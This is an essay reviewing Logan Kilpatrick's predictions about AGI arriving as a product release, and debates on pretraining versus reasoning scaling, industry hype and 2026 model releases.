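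The same data help settle whether pre-training had stalled. Raschka says it never plateaued and was merely "boring" while reinforcement learning got the attention. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pre-training. Mowshowitz's description fits OpenAI's main models better, except for the larger GPT-4.5. But the later improvement shows that Raschka was right that pre-training had not reached its limit.

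In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis of 13 OpenAI models for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to that of the mathematics model would take nearly seven years at the old rate and about one at the new rate.

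Kilpatrick's bet on reasoning looked very good in 2025, but in 2026 pre-training, which many people had dismissed, returned to prominence. OpenAI's chief scientist now gives it most of the credit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) writes that the other techniques are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. The mathematical breakthroughs support this view because they came from a model with a much lower loss, but that model could also reason at length, and prediction alone would not have produced a long proof.

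In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress came from pre-training and how much from other sources, using models anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same loss, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as it did for the best open models overall, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. That would mean roughly half of recent progress came from something other than better pre-training. Ivanov warns that the result may not hold for the leading closed models.

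General capability indexes show no matching acceleration in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a tentative explanation from three METR researchers. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and getting better at this can raise test scores while the loss barely changes. On this account, reasoning may have driven most of the gains for a while and pre-training more of them later, which would have kept overall progress fairly steady. If this hypothesis is right, both kinds of scaling were necessary for the progress since Kilpatrick's post.

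Some people doubt that either acceleration will last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, fixed the problem in early 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep fall in loss reflects OpenAI catching up, and should slow once it has. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has suggested that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

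nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that was still running in late 2026, makes a broader argument about the capability indexes. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people attribute the second change to AI agents speeding up AI research, but nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have got large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later. Each company would then have had one speed-up, with roughly constant progress before and after.

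In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, with better AI producing still better AI sooner, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If nostalgebraist is right, the indexes contain no compounding to extrapolate.

Anthropic's loss data don't fit nostalgebraist's explanation well. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and Kaplan says large-scale reinforcement learning hardly changed it. A late start on reasoning could explain Anthropic's higher capability scores, but not a faster fall in loss. gw's explanation doesn't fit well either, because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 and the company had less catching up to do. AI-assisted research could explain the faster fall, but so could more computing power or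 ordinary human discoveries, and less than a year of data is too little to tell them apart.

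## AGI as a product release, and how commentators responded

At the end of his thread, Kilpatrick predicted how AGI will arrive. He expected it to look like a product release, with many iterations and similar products from rivals soon after. This would make sense whichever kind of scaling leads to AGI. If he was right, no single day will feel like a turning point.

Mowshowitz's *AI #99* (January 2025) reprints a joke in which Altman made nearly the same prediction about o3. People would first decide that o3 was smarter than they were and that this changed everything. Ten minutes later they would ask what was for dinner, and ten minutes after that they would complain that o3 was slow and that OpenAI should "hurry up and ship o4".

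Both halves of the thread could come true if companies take different routes, even though a straight shot has no iterations and puts nothing on the market. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could release AGI in stages while SSI worked privately on ASI.

Kilpatrick also said that AGI arriving as a product release was likely the best outcome for humanity. He gave no reasons, but presumably he thought that people would have time to adjust and that no company would get far enough ahead to dictate terms. If SSI then released a superintelligence, people would have had some practice with weaker systems from other companies, but the second benefit would be lost because SSI would have something nobody else had.

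Even without SSI, a crowded market is not clearly good, because competition stops one company from holding all the power but also gives every company a reason to hurry. Demis Hassabis told the Financial Times in January 2025 that the developers competing to build AGI needed more caution and coordination. Mowshowitz's *AI #100* (2025) quotes his warning that the technology could threaten civilisation if it ran out of control or "bad actors" repurposed it.

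Companies might not keep releasing their best models, either. In the same issue, Mowshowitz discusses an economic analysis in which computing power is the main bottleneck in AI research. If that is right, Mowshowitz argues, a lab that can raise plenty of capital should not serve customers at all, unless the revenue buys more computing power than the lab could otherwise get. Chips that are serving customers can't be used for experiments at the same time. This is a better commercial argument for a straight shot than anything in Kilpatrick's thread, and it applies to Google as much as to SSI.

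### Press coverage and direct replies

Business Insider's story opened with the new path to superintelligence and mentioned Kilpatrick's preference for iterating only at the end, so a reader who stopped halfway would have missed the most important qualification.

Windows Central put the product-release prediction in its headline and quoted that post in full. Its account of the first half of the thread is less reliable. It says Kilpatrick claimed that ASI is achievable without much focus on intermediate products, when he was describing SSI's plan and explaining why he used to doubt it.

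The article also says Kilpatrick's prediction "builds on" Altman's remarks that AGI would arrive within five years and pass with little effect on society. Kilpatrick never mentioned Altman in the thread, and his prediction was about how AGI would reach the market, not what it would do to society. A product release can still have a considerable effect, as ChatGPT's did, even though similar chatbots soon followed.

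Altman didn't stick to the idea that little would change. Within a month of Kilpatrick's post, Mowshowitz's *AI #101* quoted Altman as saying that advancing AI might require "changes to the social contract" and that the whole structure of society would be up for debate. He may have meant that AGI would arrive quietly and the upheaval would come later. Kilpatrick's thread is compatible with that view, but he didn't discuss it.

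Very little published commentary responds to Kilpatrick by name. The clearest exception is an article by the Marketing AI Institute, a company that teaches marketers about AI. The article, based on a conversation with the company's founder, Paul Roetzer, describes a "flood of ASI signals" from influential people in the industry and says it "all started" when Kilpatrick "made waves on X".

Kilpatrick's post did not start the speculation about superintelligence. Altman had written in September 2024 that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away, and OpenAI had already announced o3. In *Prophecies of the Flood* (2025), Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, traces most of the speculation to o3. Kilpatrick was probably one of the first well-known people to react to o3 by talking about superintelligence, which would explain why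 someone collecting such statements in January would begin with him.

### Whether to believe the insiders

Other AI executives soon made similar claims. In early January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was starting to aim beyond it, at superintelligence. "We love our current products, but we are here for the glorious future", he added, as quoted by Cyber Daily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNBC that he had never been more confident that very powerful capabilities were close. Will Bryk, who runs the AI search company Exa, expected a "straight shot to AGI", in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, limited only by computing power. This was a purely technical forecast, unrelated to SSI's strategy.

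Mollick's essay, published on 11 January, begins with reasons for doubt. People at AI companies are raising money and boosting share prices, and may be persuading themselves of their own historical importance. Confident predictions about technology have often been decades early. The models were also still "jagged", his word for being brilliant at some tasks while failing at others that look easier.

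Mollick also argues that organisations change slowly and that a new technology has to find specific uses before it matters, so "We could have AGI right now and most people wouldn't notice". Kilpatrick predicts a quiet arrival for a different reason, which is that progress is incremental and rivals are close behind. Mollick's explanation would still hold if one company got far ahead.

Even so, Mollick did not think the predictions were mere hype. He found that the researchers and engineers believed them, and thought that public tests and demonstrations were beginning to show why. One of his examples was Google's Gemini with Deep Research. He asked it to compare ways of funding start-ups, and within minutes it had read 173 websites and written a 17-page report with 118 references. He spotted no obvious errors but found the report a bit shallow, and weak where the evidence conflicted. He worried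 less about whether the companies had the date right than about how little anyone was preparing, even for the AI that already existed.

Mowshowitz went further in *AI #99* and asked readers to take the labs' repeated claims about the promise and danger of AI "both seriously and literally". Mowshowitz granted that the people making these claims were biased and might be wrong, but was confident that they believed what they said and knew important things that outsiders did not. Mowshowitz treats a company's claims about its own products, however, as empty hype until someone proves otherwise. OpenAI's staff were saying that they knew how to build ASI and were already on a path to doing so soon, not hinting that they already had it.

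Neither writer was answering Kilpatrick. The text of Mollick's essay does not name him, and Mowshowitz was writing about the major labs, particularly OpenAI's staff. Their reasoning still applies to Kilpatrick. His sincerity is easy to accept because he was praising a competitor's plan. But sincerity is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who expect superintelligence soon are more likely to take jobs at AI companies, where they spend their days with others who expect it too. The hidden knowledge that Mowshowitz mentions would be better evidence, but Kilpatrick cited none.

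The sceptics got their best material in mid-January, when a rumour spread on X that OpenAI had made a frightening breakthrough. Thane Ruthenis, writing on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, traced it to accounts whose owners had simply begun to act like OpenAI insiders. One owner claimed to be blackmailing OpenAI's managers for permission to post secrets. As the rumour grew, the owners promised superintelligence in "weeks, not years". Ruthenis found no OpenAI employee who had joined in under a real name. The one employee who spoke up, Noam Brown, a researcher on OpenAI's reasoning models, complained of "lots of vague AI hype", according to The Decoder.

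Altman ended the episode on 20 January by writing that "Twitter hype is out of control again" and that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month. He told people to cut their expectations "100x". Fortune reported this as an attempt to quell the rumours, and it worked, since the anonymous accounts went quiet. But Altman did not withdraw his earlier statements about knowing how to build AGI. They were consistent with his denial, because a company can know, or think it knows, how to build something it has not yet built.

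Some of Altman's followers were annoyed at being blamed for the hype. Chubby, a popular and usually enthusiastic commentator on X, replied that it came from OpenAI. The reply, reprinted in *AI #101*, reminded Altman of his cryptic strawberry photos before o1 (code-named Strawberry), his haiku about the singularity, and employees who wrote about controlling an "enslaved god". Mollick found it odd that a lab working on something it called pivotal and dangerous shared its progress mainly through "vague and oracular X posts".

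Ruthenis and Chubby are both partly right. The January breakthrough seems to have been an invention. Ruthenis leans slightly towards thinking OpenAI orchestrated the rumour, citing its suspicious timing and a story about "PhD-level superagents" on the news site Axios, which Ruthenis is sure Axios coordinated with the company. Neither shows that OpenAI started the rumour. But people believed strangers with strawberry avatars because OpenAI's own staff had spent months posting in the same style. Kilpatrick's thread is much plainer than the rumours or the staff posts. He names his evidence and includes his earlier doubts, and the thread would be hard to mistake for a leak.

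Other critics, though not replying to Kilpatrick, object to claims like his in general. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says companies present AGI as the next step for language models with little proof of how big a leap it would be. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, argued in Noema magazine in 2025 that the word "inevitability" serves the people who use it. According to Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, he thinks that once people accept AGI as inevitable, they stop asking whether anyone should build it. Kilpatrick's "We are still going to get AGI" is a good example of what O'Sullivan means, and calling AGI a product release makes it sound even less like something the public could refuse.

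Cal Newport later flatly denied that Anthropic or OpenAI can create superintelligence, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He was responding to several Anthropic employees who had said online that the kinds of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Those employees were hardly advertising a product, so commercial incentives explain their statements less well than Altman's.

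### What Kilpatrick has said since

By the time Sequoia Capital interviewed him, just after Google's I/O conference in 2026, Kilpatrick had changed the order in which he expected events to happen. He said AI coding was already so good that it "does kind of feel like narrow superintelligence". He expected the same in other fields before anyone built AGI, starting with those where a computer can check the results, such as mathematics and finance, and perhaps parts of science. He called the result "jagged superintelligence".

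This is easier to defend than the thread because it accounts for where reasoning models had done well. It also makes the product-release prediction harder to apply. If AI becomes superhuman at one kind of work after another while remaining poor at others, no single release may stand out as the one that brought AGI. He may have been right that there would be no clear turning point, but for a reason he didn't give in 2024.

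He had also returned to the flywheel, the idea that products help improve models. Asked why so many developers preferred Claude or OpenAI's Codex to Gemini for programming, he said it was "really hard to make a great coding model" for long tasks without a product that does them. He said Google had realised this and brought in people from the coding start-up Windsurf, who built Google's own coding product, Antigravity. He also said feedback from Google's more than 100,000 engineers should give it an advantage. In December 2024 he had thought that test-time compute might make up for having no products, but by 2026 he was attributing Google's weakness in coding, the field closest to superintelligence, to its late start on a product.

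The interviewer, Sonya Huang, asked whether good coding agents would speed up AI research and so produce still better agents, a process often called a soft takeoff when it happens gradually. Kilpatrick said "it seems obvious that that's true", though he allowed that he might have drunk "too much Kool-Aid". He saw the effect clearly in products, where small teams at Google had built apps faster than any team there before. He saw only early signs of it in model building, partly because people still decide which experiments should get thousands of expensive chips.

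Kilpatrick is not always right about dates. In October 2025 he predicted that by the end of that year everyone would be able to make video games by describing them to an AI. When Huang read this back to him, he said it "feels close" and moved the date to 2026. He was forecasting less than three months ahead, about tools his own team builds, so his sense of what is becoming probable "by the month" deserves some caution.

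### The prediction against 2026

Definitions of AGI differ so much that people who use a loose one can say it has already arrived as a product release, while people who use a strict one can say it hasn't arrived. The lack of a historic moment fits both views, so it is poor evidence that Kilpatrick was right.

His expectation that similar products would follow quickly is easier to check, and it has held up well. Three weeks after his post, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that soon became Mowshowitz's first choice for a large share of questions. OpenAI had first previewed o1 only four months earlier. DeepSeek also shows that a company can avoid commercial pressure without hiding its work. *AI #99* cites an analysis by the newsletter ChinaTalk, which found that DeepSeek had no business model and raised no outside capital, yet still released its models.

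The lead has changed repeatedly. Kilpatrick recalled that in December 2025 people were saying Google had won with Gemini 3, but by January they were talking about coding agents instead. Huang's developer friends mostly used Claude at first, then split about evenly between Claude and Codex.

Claude Mythos Preview fits the product-release pattern less well. Because the model was so good at hacking, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in April 2026, so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, reported a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less certain practical gain in finding them. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. This still looks like a product release,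 though it came about two months later and with restrictions.

Unreleased models are a bigger problem for Kilpatrick's view. The public learned what OpenAI's internal model could do from its result on the unit distance conjecture, but could not try the model. People can't get used to a system they can't use, and rivals can't easily match it. If the best models do their most important work inside the labs, the public will see a smooth series of similar products but not the growing differences that matter.

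Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that by the summer, labs and investors were organising around the idea that AI was beginning to improve itself. Lilian Weng had left Thinking Machines Lab, which she co-founded, to lead work on self-improving AI at OpenAI. Richard Socher's start-up Recursive Superintelligence had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue it. Discovery Loop, which had money and computing power from Google, planned to use its automated research system on its own AI designs first.
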